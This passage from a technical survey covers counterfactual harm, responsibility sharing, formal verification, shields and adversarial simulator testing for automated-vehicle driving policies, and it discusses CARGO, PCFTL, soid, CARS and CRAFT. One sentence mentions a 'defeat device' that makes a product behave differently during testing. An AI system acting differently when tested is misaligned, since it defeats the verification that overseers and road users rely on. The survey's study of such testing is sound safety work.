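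Mu and Najib show that the memory needed to calculate a share of responsibility grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The same holds for checking statements about responsibility in a logic they define, and their bound is no worse than the known one for a similar logic without responsibility. Running time is the harder limit because their algorithm goes through every possible group of vehicles, and there are 1,024 groups for ten vehicles and about a million for twenty.

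They also define each agent's utility as its expected reward minus λ times its share, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Their equilibrium for the junction is unreliable because the formula behind it gives a crash probability of zero when neither car brakes, even though the example makes a crash certain in that case.

### Training cooperating vehicles with CARGO

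*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a responsibility score to train automated vehicles that merge onto a motorway among human drivers. Each vehicle can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or keep its lane and speed. The score compares the risk of the vehicle's action with the risk of the action a safer version of the same driver would have taken.

To estimate risk, a generative model produces eight possible five-step futures for each candidate action and each automated vehicle the action might affect. A second model predicts the safety cost of each future from collisions and short times to collision. The tail risk ρⱼ(a) is the average cost to vehicle j in the two worst of the eight futures. This estimate is also a forecast, although the generative model uses the same random inputs for each action.

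For each vehicle, causal weights determine how much the risk to every other vehicle counts. A network predicts another vehicle's next action given what the first vehicle did, and compares this with the average prediction over everything the first vehicle could have done. It repeats the comparison for 64 guesses about shared conditions such as congestion, which can make two cars slow down without either influencing the other. If the confidence that the influence is real exceeds 80%, that confidence becomes the weight. Otherwise the weight is zero. A vehicle's weight for its own risk is always 1.

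The safe reference policy takes the current policy π and shifts probability towards actions with a low weighted average risk ρ(a):

π_ref(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−ρ(a))

The responsibility for taking action a at one step is then

Σⱼ wⱼ · max{0, ρⱼ(a) − E_ref[ρⱼ]}

where wⱼ is the causal weight and E_ref is the average under the reference policy. Taking the maximum separately for each vehicle stops a lower risk to one from cancelling a higher risk to another. CARGO averages the result over the episode.

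Suppose a merging car is equally likely to speed up or slow down, one other car is nearby, and the causal weight between them is 1.

| Action | Risk to merging car | Risk to other car | Average risk | Reference probability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.19 |
| Slow down | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 73% | 0.27 |

Under the reference policy, the average risk is 1.73 to the merging car and 1.81 to the other. Speeding up adds 4 − 1.81 = 2.19 to the other car's risk. Slowing down adds 2 − 1.73 = 0.27 to the merging car's own risk, so even the safer action has a positive score. A car that followed the reference policy exactly would have an average score of 0.79, whereas with counterfactual harm, copying the default always gives zero.

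A more serious weakness is that the reference policy depends on the driver's own habits, so a more reckless driver is held to a more lenient standard. If the merging car already sped up 99% of the time, the reference policy would do so 97% of the time, and the responsibility for speeding up would fall from 2.19 to 0.08. A fixed default doesn't have this problem.

The score also sums over automated vehicles only, so a merge that made two human drivers collide would add nothing to it unless the merge also endangered an automated vehicle.

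### From responsibility to a policy update

In each round of training, CARGO first looks for a small policy change that increases the reward, without subtracting responsibility from that reward. If every vehicle's predicted safety cost is within its limit, CARGO accepts the new policy and ignores responsibility. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest policy that meets the limits and also reduces each vehicle's risk by a required amount.

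With the published settings, a vehicle with responsibility χ has to reduce its risk by 2χ/(χ + 1), capped at half the reduction that a small policy change could achieve. Before the cap, a vehicle that scored 2.19 for the episode would have to reduce its risk by 1.37, and one that scored 0.27 by 0.42. If no policy meets all the requirements, CARGO scales them down in steps, then drops them, and as a last resort keeps the old policy. It also separately rewards vehicles that prompt others to act in ways that help the team.

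Teng and colleagues tested CARGO in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, on a 520-metre road with a 100-metre merging section. Light traffic had two or three automated vehicles and as many human-driven ones, and heavy traffic had four or five of each. They compared CARGO with six other learning methods and one conventional planner. An episode succeeded if every vehicle on the ramp merged and no vehicle crashed.

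| Traffic | Success, CARGO | Success, best rival | Crashes, CARGO | Crashes, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88.0% | 83.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 50.7% | 48.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Heavy | 31.0% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The best competing method differs from column to column. In heavy traffic, CARGO had less than half as many crashes as any other method, but about 64% of its episodes ended without a crash and with at least one vehicle still unmerged.

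Removing parts of the method in heavy traffic gives some idea of what responsibility contributes.

| Version | Success | Crashes | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 |
| Equal responsibility for all vehicles | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 |
| No responsibility or safety correction | 11.0% | 14.3% | 17.4 |
| No reward for helping others | 2.3% | 19.3% | 20.5 |

Dividing responsibility equally made every vehicle slow down and more than halved the success rate. The difference in crashes between the first two versions is within the variation across test runs, although it was clearer in light traffic (2% against 7%). So in heavy traffic, assigning responsibility to particular vehicles mainly kept traffic moving, and the reward for helping others mattered more for both success and safety.

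In light traffic, replacing CARGO's safety correction with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier raised the crash rate to 22.7%. This is weak evidence against multipliers, because this one was probably poorly tuned. The basic learning algorithm that CARGO builds on crashed in only 10.7% of episodes on its own.

The results also do not establish that the score identifies the right vehicle. Teng and colleagues announce a test of this but report no results. They did test how well the method finds causal links, using three vehicles with known influences and a hidden shared preference. When the direct influences were fairly strong, the method almost never found a false link. When they were weak, it found the true links more than 90% of the time, but also reported one false link 68% of the time.

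### Whether the shares should add up to one

When several vehicles contribute to a collision, their training penalties don't have to add up to the total harm, unlike the shares of a repair bill divided by an insurer. Requiring them to add up can weaken the incentive to drive safely.

In the snowy junction example, suppose a crash is a loss of 10, and the delay from braking is a loss of 7 for car 1 and 3 for car 2. If neither car brakes, the total expected loss is 10. If either brakes alone, it falls to 9. But with Shapley shares, braking saves car 1 only 6.4 and car 2 only 2.4, which is less than each loses from the delay, so neither brakes. With one-at-a-time harm, the savings are 8 and 4, which match the real reduction in expected crash losses, so either car would have a reason to brake.

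Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that controlling it requires incentives that don't balance the budget. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short argument for the case where the sharing rules are smooth. For effort to be efficient, each member must gain the full value of any extra output. But if the shares always add up to the output, the members' combined gain from one more unit is only one unit.

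Fixing the total has another drawback. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if blame always adds up to the total loss, is equal for equal contributors and is zero for those who contributed nothing, then an agent's blame must sometimes increase when that agent improves the team's result. The Shapley value has this defect. They propose an alternative in which blame never exceeds the total loss, but it assigns much less blame when more agents have to act together, and one-at-a-time blame is also too low in those cases.

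Even so, dividing a penalty can help agents learn. If every vehicle receives the whole penalty, learning what each one's action contributed is difficult. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides a team's violation according to how strongly each agent's action affected it, with shares that add up to one. Three simulated robots pushing a package past an obstacle succeeded safely in 35.6% of episodes with these shares, but in at most 5.6% with equal ones. In a traffic-control task, however, equal shares let more vehicles through with almost no extra congestion. The measure of each action's effect also ignores direction, so a robot pushing the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one pushing towards it.

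When both cars must brake to avoid a crash, Shapley shares have one clear advantage over one-at-a-time harm. If only one car brakes, the crash still happens, but that car's share falls from a half to zero and the other car's share rises to 1. Each car therefore has a reason to brake.

How much the total of the shares matters depends on how harm is weighted. With a fixed weight, vehicles fail to prevent avoidable crashes if their shares are too small, and drive more cautiously than necessary if their shares are too large. The total matters much less when harm is limited to zero and its weight is a multiplier that rises until the vehicles meet that limit, because the multiplier makes up for small shares. It then matters mainly that every vehicle that could have helped prevent the harm has a positive share, and that driving more safely reduces that share.

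For two cars, a designer could calculate such shares by running the simulator four times from each state under the same noise, once for each combination of learned and default policies. If both learned policies copy their defaults, all four runs are identical and both shares are zero, so the constraint can still be met. The number of runs doubles with each extra vehicle, so for busy traffic the designer would have to sample some of the combinations or include only the vehicles close enough to matter.

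## Verifying a policy with counterfactual questions

Training enforces a harm constraint only approximately, by averaging over sampled episodes, whether the constraint covers one vehicle or several. A developer who wants to release the trained policy can make three claims about its safety, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
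| Average harm stayed within its limit during training | The training record | How the finished policy behaves in states that training rarely visited |
| The finished policy has a property with at least a stated probability | Many runs of the fixed policy, or a calculation from a model | The episodes in which the property fails, and any conditions missing from the tests |
| No state that the policy can reach is unsafe | A proof, or a mechanism that overrides unsafe actions | Whether the real vehicle and road match the model |

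Meeting a constraint in training guarantees little about the finished policy. In Vaskov and colleagues' tests, one tractor-trailer policy had met its constraint in training but broke the safety requirement in a fifth of the starting states from which full braking would have been safe. A stated probability of safety is also much weaker than a proof, because a policy that parks safely with probability 0.99 still fails about once in a hundred attempts.

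### Stating the property

A program can check a property only if someone states it precisely. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. In this language, "park within 40 steps without a collision" becomes

¬collision U[0,40] parked

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula is true of a run if the truck is parked at some step from 0 to 40 and has not collided at any earlier step. It is false if the truck collides at step 12 and parks at step 30, or if it is still manoeuvring after step 40. The formula ignores a collision at the very step of parking, so a careful designer would replace "parked" with "parked and not in collision".

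Ordinary probabilistic temporal logics put a threshold on such a formula, for example a probability of at least 0.99, and evaluate it for one fixed policy. Kazemi and Paoletti extend them with PCFTL, short for Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic. Its main operator has the form

I@t. P≥p(φ)

which is true if the property φ would have had probability at least p had the change I taken effect t steps ago and remained in force. With t = 0, this is a forecast. With a larger t, it is a counterfactual about a recorded run.

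Suppose a truck is following its learned policy π and a more cautious policy π′ is available. A query about switching now is

{π ← π′}@0. P≥0.99(¬collision U[0,40] parked)

which is true if switching to π′ at this moment would give the truck at least a 99% chance of parking within 40 steps without a collision. Now suppose the truck has just crashed. A query about switching to the default policy µ five steps earlier is

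{π ← µ}@5. P≥0.9(G[0,5] ¬collision)

where G means "at every step in this period". It is true if the default would have had at least a 90% chance of avoiding a collision up to the moment of the recorded crash. The second query leaves out parking because a default that only brakes would never reach the parking space.

If harm means a crash that the default would have avoided, then for a crash that has already happened, the probability in this query is also the probability that the learned policy did harm. But the five-step period may be too short, because the default might only have delayed the crash. PCFTL allows a longer period, such as G[0,15], in which case the calculation uses noise inferred from the record for the first five steps and fresh random noise for the other ten.

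In the journal version of the PCFTL paper, Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025) illustrate the calculation with a robot that starts at position (0, 0). Its next position is the sum of its current position, its action and random noise. The unsafe region is where the first coordinate is at least 1 and the second is at least 2.

| Step | Recorded action | Recorded position | Noise inferred | Changed action | Position after the change |
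|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.75) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1.3, 2.1) | (0.5, 0.35) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 1.4) |

The recorded run ends in the unsafe region, but the changed run stays out of it. This answer is certain because the record determines the noise exactly. In a model with discrete states and transition probabilities, many noise values fit the same record, so the answer is a probability.

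PCFTL also has an operator for the difference between two policies' probabilities of success. Like the treatment effect, this difference can hide harm, because crashes prevented on one road offset crashes caused on another.

### Checking a query by sampling

To check a query, Kazemi and Paoletti repeat four steps:

1. Draw noise that fits the recorded steps, using the Gumbel-max model, and fresh noise for any later steps.
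2. Run the changed policy with this noise from the state where the change takes effect.
3. Record a success if the property holds on this run and a failure if it does not.
4. Stop if the results so far are decisive. Otherwise, draw again.

The stopping rule is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For a threshold of 0.9 and a margin of 0.02, it compares how well the results fit a true probability of 0.88 and one of 0.92. The ratio of the first likelihood to the second starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96, and each failure by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5, so one failure cancels about nine successes. In the experiments, the policy passed if the ratio fell to 0.21 and failed if it rose to 16. With these limits, a policy can pass after 36 successes in a row or fail after 7 failures in a row.

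These limits allow a 20% chance of passing a policy whose true probability is 0.88 and a 5% chance of failing one whose true probability is 0.92. For a safety test, swapping the two error rates would be better, since passing a bad policy is the more dangerous mistake. A policy would then need 63 successes in a row to pass.

The first experiment used a four-by-four grid in which a robot had to reach a goal within 10 steps and avoid an unsafe area. With probability 0.1, the robot took a different action from the one its policy chose. Kazemi and Paoletti recorded 100 runs of a deliberately poor policy and used 20 samples per run to estimate how the best policy would have done under the same noise. They repeated this 1,000 times. The best policy usually did better, but it did less well if the switch to it came one step late.

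They also compared the average of these counterfactual probabilities with a direct forecast for the best policy and found no visible difference. This comparison is a useful test of the sampling code, but it can't show that the Gumbel-max model is right, because any causal model that reproduces the transition probabilities gives the same average over all recorded runs.

The other experiments used four tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. One policy had trained for 10 million steps and the other for only 200 steps. The researchers tested each task twice, switching to the barely trained policy at the start of a 50-step run in one test and 10 steps into the run in the other.

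| Question | Answer in all eight tests | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fully trained policy succeed with probability at least 0.9? | Yes | 75–125 |
| Would the barely trained policy have done so? | No | 25–50 |
| Would switching to it have made success more likely? | No | 50–100 |

The low sample counts mostly reflect how different the policies were. If the true probability were close to 0.9, the same test would need about 240 samples on average. The four tasks also had no hazards, so they tested the policies' ability to reach a goal but not their safety.

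Drawing more samples does not correct a wrong causal model. In the crash analysed earlier with four causal models, the default has a 50% chance of avoiding the crash under Gumbel-max, so a query with a threshold of 0.9 would fail. The same query would pass under the model where that chance is 100%.

Errors in the transition probabilities can also change the answer. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* gives an example in which a different dose at one step would apparently have saved a sepsis patient. Other transition probabilities that fit the same data might imply that the patient would have deteriorated whatever the dose at that step. The paper's method finds the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected return to a target under every model it allows. A cautious developer could likewise pass a policy only if the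 lowest probability in the range for a PCFTL query is above the threshold.

### Why rare crashes need so many samples

Sometimes a developer needs an estimate of the probability itself. For a result that is either 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent samples that is always enough:

n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

Here δ is the largest acceptable error and 1 − α is the confidence. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, n = 3.689/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445. Estimating the difference between two policies' probabilities takes four times as many, 73,778, because each paired result can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

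An error of 0.01 is far too large for estimating how often rare crashes happen. If a policy crashes in one episode in a million, an estimate of "between 0 and 1%" is correct but useless. The table shows how many episodes a more informative test needs.

| Crash rate | Episodes without a crash needed to rule out a higher rate | Episodes needed to measure this rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 38,000 |
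| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 384 million |

Both columns assume 95% confidence. The numbers are inversely proportional to the crash rate because only crashes provide much information about it, and measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 384 crashes. The middle column is optimistic because a single crash means starting a larger test. A policy with a true crash rate exactly at the limit would finish the test without a crash only 5% of the time.

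Counterfactual questions about a recorded crash largely avoid this problem, because the rare event has already happened. Kazemi and Paoletti point out that ordinary simulation would rarely reproduce the circumstances of such a run. The 18,445 samples are then enough to estimate the default's chance of avoiding the crash to within 0.01. Collecting them may still be slow, because rejection sampling discards noise that does not fit the record. If a recorded step had a probability of one in a thousand, the program would need about a thousand draws to keep one.

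Calculating the probability from a model of the transitions also avoids sampling error. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, do this during training. They require the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be below a limit and check this on a simplified model built from the agent's experience. When the check fails, the program extracts a small part of the model that is enough to break the limit, and the agent practises there offline. This reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms and 29.1% compared with earlier safety methods. However, the model treats every state as safe until the agent finds otherwise, so a successful check covers only the dangers the agent has already met.

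### Questioning the decision program

Sampling can miss a rare input that makes a vehicle behave badly. A logic solver can instead cover every input in a chosen range. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that uses a solver to answer questions about a car's decision program:

1. An investigator takes from the log what the car perceived at a critical moment and lets some of the values vary, such as the other car's turn signal.
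2. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the inputs and records the conditions that lead to each possible path through the code. This technique is called symbolic execution.
3. The solver looks for values within the allowed range that satisfy those conditions and would have made the car act differently.

If no such values exist, the car would have done the same thing for every input in the range. Otherwise, the solver returns an input for which the car would have acted differently. The investigator can therefore learn what the car would always have done and what it might have done.

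In the test case, a simulated car saw another car signalling a right turn and entered the junction without right of way. The other car went straight on and they collided. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the first car with different rewards. The standard version had a heavy penalty for crashing, the impatient one a reward only for speed, and the "pathological" one a large reward for crashing. All three entered the junction, so the log alone could not distinguish them.

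| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter the junction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have entered whatever the other car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have entered whatever the signal, with the other car anywhere in a chosen range? | No | Yes | No |

The first question took about 4 seconds to answer, the second 8 and the third around 3 minutes. Letting the position vary raised the number of paths through the program from 3 to 19. Adding an irrelevant third car created no new paths but doubled the time for the question about signals.

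The tool examines the whole program, so it can find errors outside the learned model. In a medical example, a program calculated body mass index with a formula for kilograms and metres, but its inputs were in pounds and inches. The calculated index was far too low, so the program's decision tree classified a patient as low risk. The solver took 4 seconds to find a weight that would have changed the classification to high risk. Testing the decision tree alone would have missed the error, because the tree was correct.

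These answers show what the car would have decided, not whether it would have crashed. The tool has no model of traffic and keeps the surroundings fixed after the critical moment. If it shows that the car would have waited, a developer still needs a simulator to determine whether waiting would have prevented the collision, and therefore whether entering did harm. The tool also assumes that the program has no randomness. Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks, which many learned driving policies use, for future work.

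Some questions have no natural time limit, such as whether a vehicle would ever have become stuck. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) develops a logic for infinite sequences of events. It builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which judges a counterfactual by the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. With infinite sequences, there may be no most similar world. Suppose a car never brakes permanently, and we ask what would have happened if it eventually had. Starting at step 100 changes less of the record than starting at step 10, and starting at step 1,000 changes even less, so a later start always gives a more similar world.

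Finkbeiner and Siber therefore require the result to hold for every sufficiently similar sequence in which the condition is met. Two alternatives may also be impossible to rank by similarity, for example if one changes only the first action and the other only the second. Their stricter version of "would" requires the result to hold whichever way the sequence changes. They prove that a computer can always decide such questions for a sequence that ends in a repeating loop, if the system and the measure of similarity can be written in their temporal logic. The worst-case computing time grows extremely fast, and the paper reports no experiments.

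### Enforcing safety at every step

Showing that no reachable state is unsafe requires a method that covers every action the policy might take, such as reachability analysis, which computes the viability kernel. A truck approaching a wall is safe as long as its actions keep it inside the kernel, where its distance to the wall is at least its stopping distance.

A shield checks this before each action. Suppose the truck is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a policy that selects an action every half second. It needs 10 metres to stop. At 17.5 metres from the wall, the shield lets it coast, because it will still have 12.5 metres left at the next step. At 12.5 metres, coasting would leave only 7.5 metres, so the shield applies the brakes. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the proof depends only on the shield and its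 model of the truck.

A control barrier function gives a smoother form of protection. It is a function B of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must choose actions that keep the rate of change of B at or above −cB, where c is a positive constant, so B can approach zero but cannot cross it. For the truck, B can be the gap minus the stopping distance, v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking limit. The rule then limits the truck's acceleration to b(cB/v − 1). The table gives this limit at 10 metres per second with c = 0.5 per second.

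| Gap (m) | B (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

The truck has to start braking gently once the gap is below 30 metres, whereas the shield intervenes only at the last safe moment. A smaller c makes the truck brake earlier. The formula takes little compute to evaluate, so a barrier function avoids the large grids that reachability analysis often needs. However, someone has to find a suitable function and prove that the vehicle can always obey the rule, which is easy for one truck and a wall but much harder in traffic.

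### Combining a shield with a harm constraint

Shields and barrier functions help little once a crash is unavoidable, because no action can keep the vehicle in the safe region. A harm constraint still applies, since it distinguishes a milder crash from a worse one.

A simple way to combine the shield and the constraint is to use the same policy, such as full braking, as both the shield's backup and the constraint's default. While braking can still prevent a crash, the shield blocks any action that would make a crash unavoidable by braking. Once braking can no longer prevent a crash, the learned policy may act if a simulation predicts a result no worse than braking would produce, and otherwise the vehicle brakes.

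In the earlier example of a car with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, a shield with only a braking backup would make the car brake and hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The combined system would let the learned policy avoid the crash by swerving into an empty lane. The noise is still unknown at that moment, so the simulation would have to cover a range of road conditions.

The shield can also interfere with training. If it corrects every dangerous action, the measured harm is zero and the agent has no incentive to learn to drive safely without it. In a simulator, the developer can avoid this by calculating harm from a separate run in which the agent's proposed actions take effect. The finished policy should then need fewer corrections and be less dangerous if the shield fails.

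### When the model is wrong

Suppose the road is slippery and the truck can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of the 5 in the shield's model. Even a shield that reacts instantly will wait until the wall is 10 metres away before braking, because in its model the truck can still stop from there. The truck then hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 10) = 6.3 metres per second. The safety proof is correct, but only for a truck that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A barrier function or a reachability calculation with the same braking figure has the same flaw.

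Designing the shield for the worst road restores the guarantee, but the shield must then act earlier. With braking of 3 metres per second squared, a truck travelling at 10 metres per second needs the shield to act 16.7 metres from the wall. At 20 metres per second, the distance rises from 40 metres to 67. The truck must keep these distances on dry roads too unless it can measure friction, in which case the proof also depends on the sensor. If the model's noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no safety margin covers every case, and the proof can only give a probability of avoiding the wall.

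Proofs about software depend on similar assumptions. Judson and colleagues assume that the program and logs they analyse match those in the real car, and mention the risk of a "defeat device", which makes a product behave differently during testing. Secure logging can make this assumption more credible.

A truck can check its braking model while driving by comparing its measured deceleration with the model's prediction. If the measured value is lower, the shield should use the measured value from then on. But if the truck first brakes on the ice when it needs to stop for the wall, it may already be too close to stop.

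## Testing policies in driving simulators

However good a shield's braking model is, a developer still needs to see how the finished policy behaves in traffic. Simulators allow this without endangering anyone, and a counterfactual test in one has four steps:

1. Choose scenarios from recorded traffic, design them by hand, or have a program search for dangerous ones.
2. Run the policy in each scenario and record collisions and progress. Progress matters because a policy can avoid crashes by going nowhere, and most of CARGO's episodes in heavy traffic ended without a crash but with a vehicle still unmerged.
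3. Replay each scenario with one thing changed.
4. Sort the crashes into those a default policy would have prevented and those it would not.

The change in step 3 determines what the test measures. Changing another vehicle's behaviour tests how the policy handles unexpected events, while replacing the tested vehicle's own behaviour with a default tests whether the policy did harm. A policy can do harm even if it crashes less often overall than the default.

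### Changing what other drivers do

An early method, counterfactual policy evaluation, tests a policy while it drives. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to merge onto a highway in a simulator called BARK. It reached its goal in 32% of episodes and crashed in 48%. They then added a check before the policy could act:

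1. Copy the current traffic situation once for each nearby vehicle and each of three behaviours: slowing by 2 metres per second each second, holding speed, and speeding up by the same amount.
2. Simulate each copy for one second. The learned policy drives its own car, and the chosen vehicle follows its new behaviour whatever happens around it.
3. Calculate the share of copies that end in a collision. If it exceeds a threshold, a conventional rule-based driver takes over. Otherwise, the learned policy drives.

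With four other vehicles there are 12 copies, so one collision gives a rate of 8.3%. The best threshold was zero. In 250 episodes with that threshold, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes and never crashed. Higher thresholds let the learned policy drive more often but led to collisions again.

After 250 episodes without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Hart and Knoll also don't report how well the rule-based driver would have done alone, so some of the increase from 32% to 99.8% may be due to the driver that took over rather than to the check.

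Later methods search for dangerous situations before a driving policy is released. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded scenes in which nothing went wrong and looks for the driver whose caution kept the scene safe. In one scene, a car on a side road waits while the tested car passes, but in the counterfactual version the waiting car pulls out.

To choose which vehicle to alter, the program scores every possible conflict. Where two paths cross, the score is the vehicles' relative speed divided by the sum of half a second and the gap between their arrival times. At a relative speed of 12 metres per second, a vehicle that arrives one second after the tested car scores 12/1.5 = 8, and one that arrives 3.5 seconds after it scores 3. A generative traffic model then produces new paths for all the vehicles, while the program pulls the chosen vehicle towards the crossing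 point and shrinks the gap in arrival times towards zero. The other vehicles respond in the way the traffic model has learned.

Jing and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table gives averages for simulations lasting 8 to 10 seconds. The last column is the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions of the vehicles.

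| Method | Scenes with a collision | Distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |

The researchers ran each method 16 times on each scene and kept the most dangerous attempt. The collision rates therefore measure how well each method finds crashes, not how often a driver's lapse would cause one.

Choosing the right vehicle affected collisions less than the method's premise implies. In shorter simulations with everything else the same, the method's choice led to collisions in 11% of scenes and a random choice in 10%. The method's choice mainly kept the traffic closer to the recording, at an average distance of 0.72 metres instead of 1.02. Shrinking the arrival gap had a larger effect on collisions, and removing that step lowered them from 11% to 7.5%. On scenes from a second dataset (nuPlan), CounterScene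 and CCDiff both produced collisions in 40.2% of seven-second simulations, and CCDiff produced more in shorter ones.

Jing and colleagues count collisions without checking whether the tested car could have avoided them. In two of the crashes they illustrate, the altered vehicle drives into the back of the tested car. Braking, the usual default, would probably have made those impacts worse.

### Labelling crashes as preventable

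*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a method that trains a simulated attacker to approach the tested car and hit it. CARS then replays each crash with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed. If the reference driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the crash to the tested policy.

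The reference comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, then gradually increases braking to at most 6 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the driver needs about 53 metres to stop.

On nuScenes, CARS produced 408 crashes, and the reference driver avoided 88.7% of them. The table compares this with three other ways of generating crashes. The last column shows the share of time steps in which the attacker exceeded set limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

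| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |

The SafeSim figure is based on only about 29 crashes, but the differences are large. A simpler model of the attacker's movements halved CARS's own figure to 45.2% and raised infeasible motion to 27.4%. The choice of reference driver also matters. A Japanese model of a competent driver avoided 79.7% of the 408 crashes, and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoided 97.1%. Only 2.2% were unavoidable for all three reference drivers.

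If the reference driver avoids a crash in the replay, the crash was preventable. A crash that the reference driver doesn't avoid may still have been preventable, because the replay tests only one way of braking, and another driver might have braked earlier, accelerated clear or steered. In the earlier example of an obstacle 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a driver with the reference's reaction time and braking would hit it at about 17 metres per second, but a prompt swerve could avoid it. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of crashes that were preventable.

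The gap between this bound and the true share is probably wider at roundabouts, where the reference driver avoided only 57.5% of crashes, compared with 76.4% on Chinese highways. The reference driver never steers, and it brakes only if the other vehicle is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards it. Many of the remaining roundabout crashes may have been preventable in ways it cannot attempt.

The lower bound also assumes that the replayed car obeys physical limits, which the published formula does not ensure. The formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from the recorded speed, which may already be falling because the tested policy braked too. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the replayed car slows at 12, more than ordinary tyres allow. The replay could then label an unavoidable crash preventable. Limiting the total braking to 6 would fix this.

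Developers should report the number of preventable crashes as well as their share of all crashes. Suppose a policy crashes 100 times in a fixed set of scenarios, and 90 of those crashes are preventable. If retraining removes 80 of the preventable crashes, 10 of the remaining 20 are preventable. The number of preventable crashes has fallen from 90 to 10, but their share has fallen only from 90% to 50%. A policy with 50 preventable crashes out of 100 would have the same share as the retrained policy but five times as many preventable crashes.

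### Fine-tuning with alternative futures

Counterfactuals can also improve a driving policy that has already learned by imitating recorded drivers. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this in the CARLA simulator. At each state the car visits, a simplified simulation runs the policy's candidate paths for two seconds and gives each a return based on progress, obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions. Each path's score is its return minus the candidates' average return, divided by the standard deviation of their returns.

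| Situation | Returns of three candidate paths | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| One path crashes | 10, 10, −20 | 0.7, 0.7, −1.4 |
| Every path crashes | −20, −30, −40 | 1.2, 0, −1.2 |

In these invented cases, the mildest of three crashes scores higher than a safe path in the other group. This scoring is appropriate when a crash is unavoidable, because the policy gets credit for making it milder. But each path is scored against the average of the policy's own proposals. If every proposal is reckless, the least reckless one still scores well, whereas all of them would count as harmful compared with a fixed default.

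CRAFT combines these scores with penalties for collisions and rule violations that occur when the car actually drives in CARLA. It also discourages large departures from the original policy. The table shows success rates for three policies on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes.

| Policy | Before fine-tuning | PPO, executed driving only | Alternative futures only | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
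| HiP-AD | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| MindDrive | 40.5% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 45.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

Training on alternative futures improved all three policies, but it helped SparseDriveV2 slightly less than ordinary PPO did. Adding feedback from executed driving gained HiP-AD one more route, MindDrive seven and SparseDriveV2 five. The HiP-AD gain could easily be chance, because repeated tests of other policies varied by about one or two routes. With more training data, CRAFT kept improving the policy, but training on alternative futures alone began to make it worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in the simplified simulation become the main obstacle at that stage.

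Fine-tuning did not improve every skill. Success at merging fell from 46.3% to 40.0% for HiP-AD and from 43.8% to 40.0% for SparseDriveV2, though it rose for MindDrive.

### Learning to work with a recovery system

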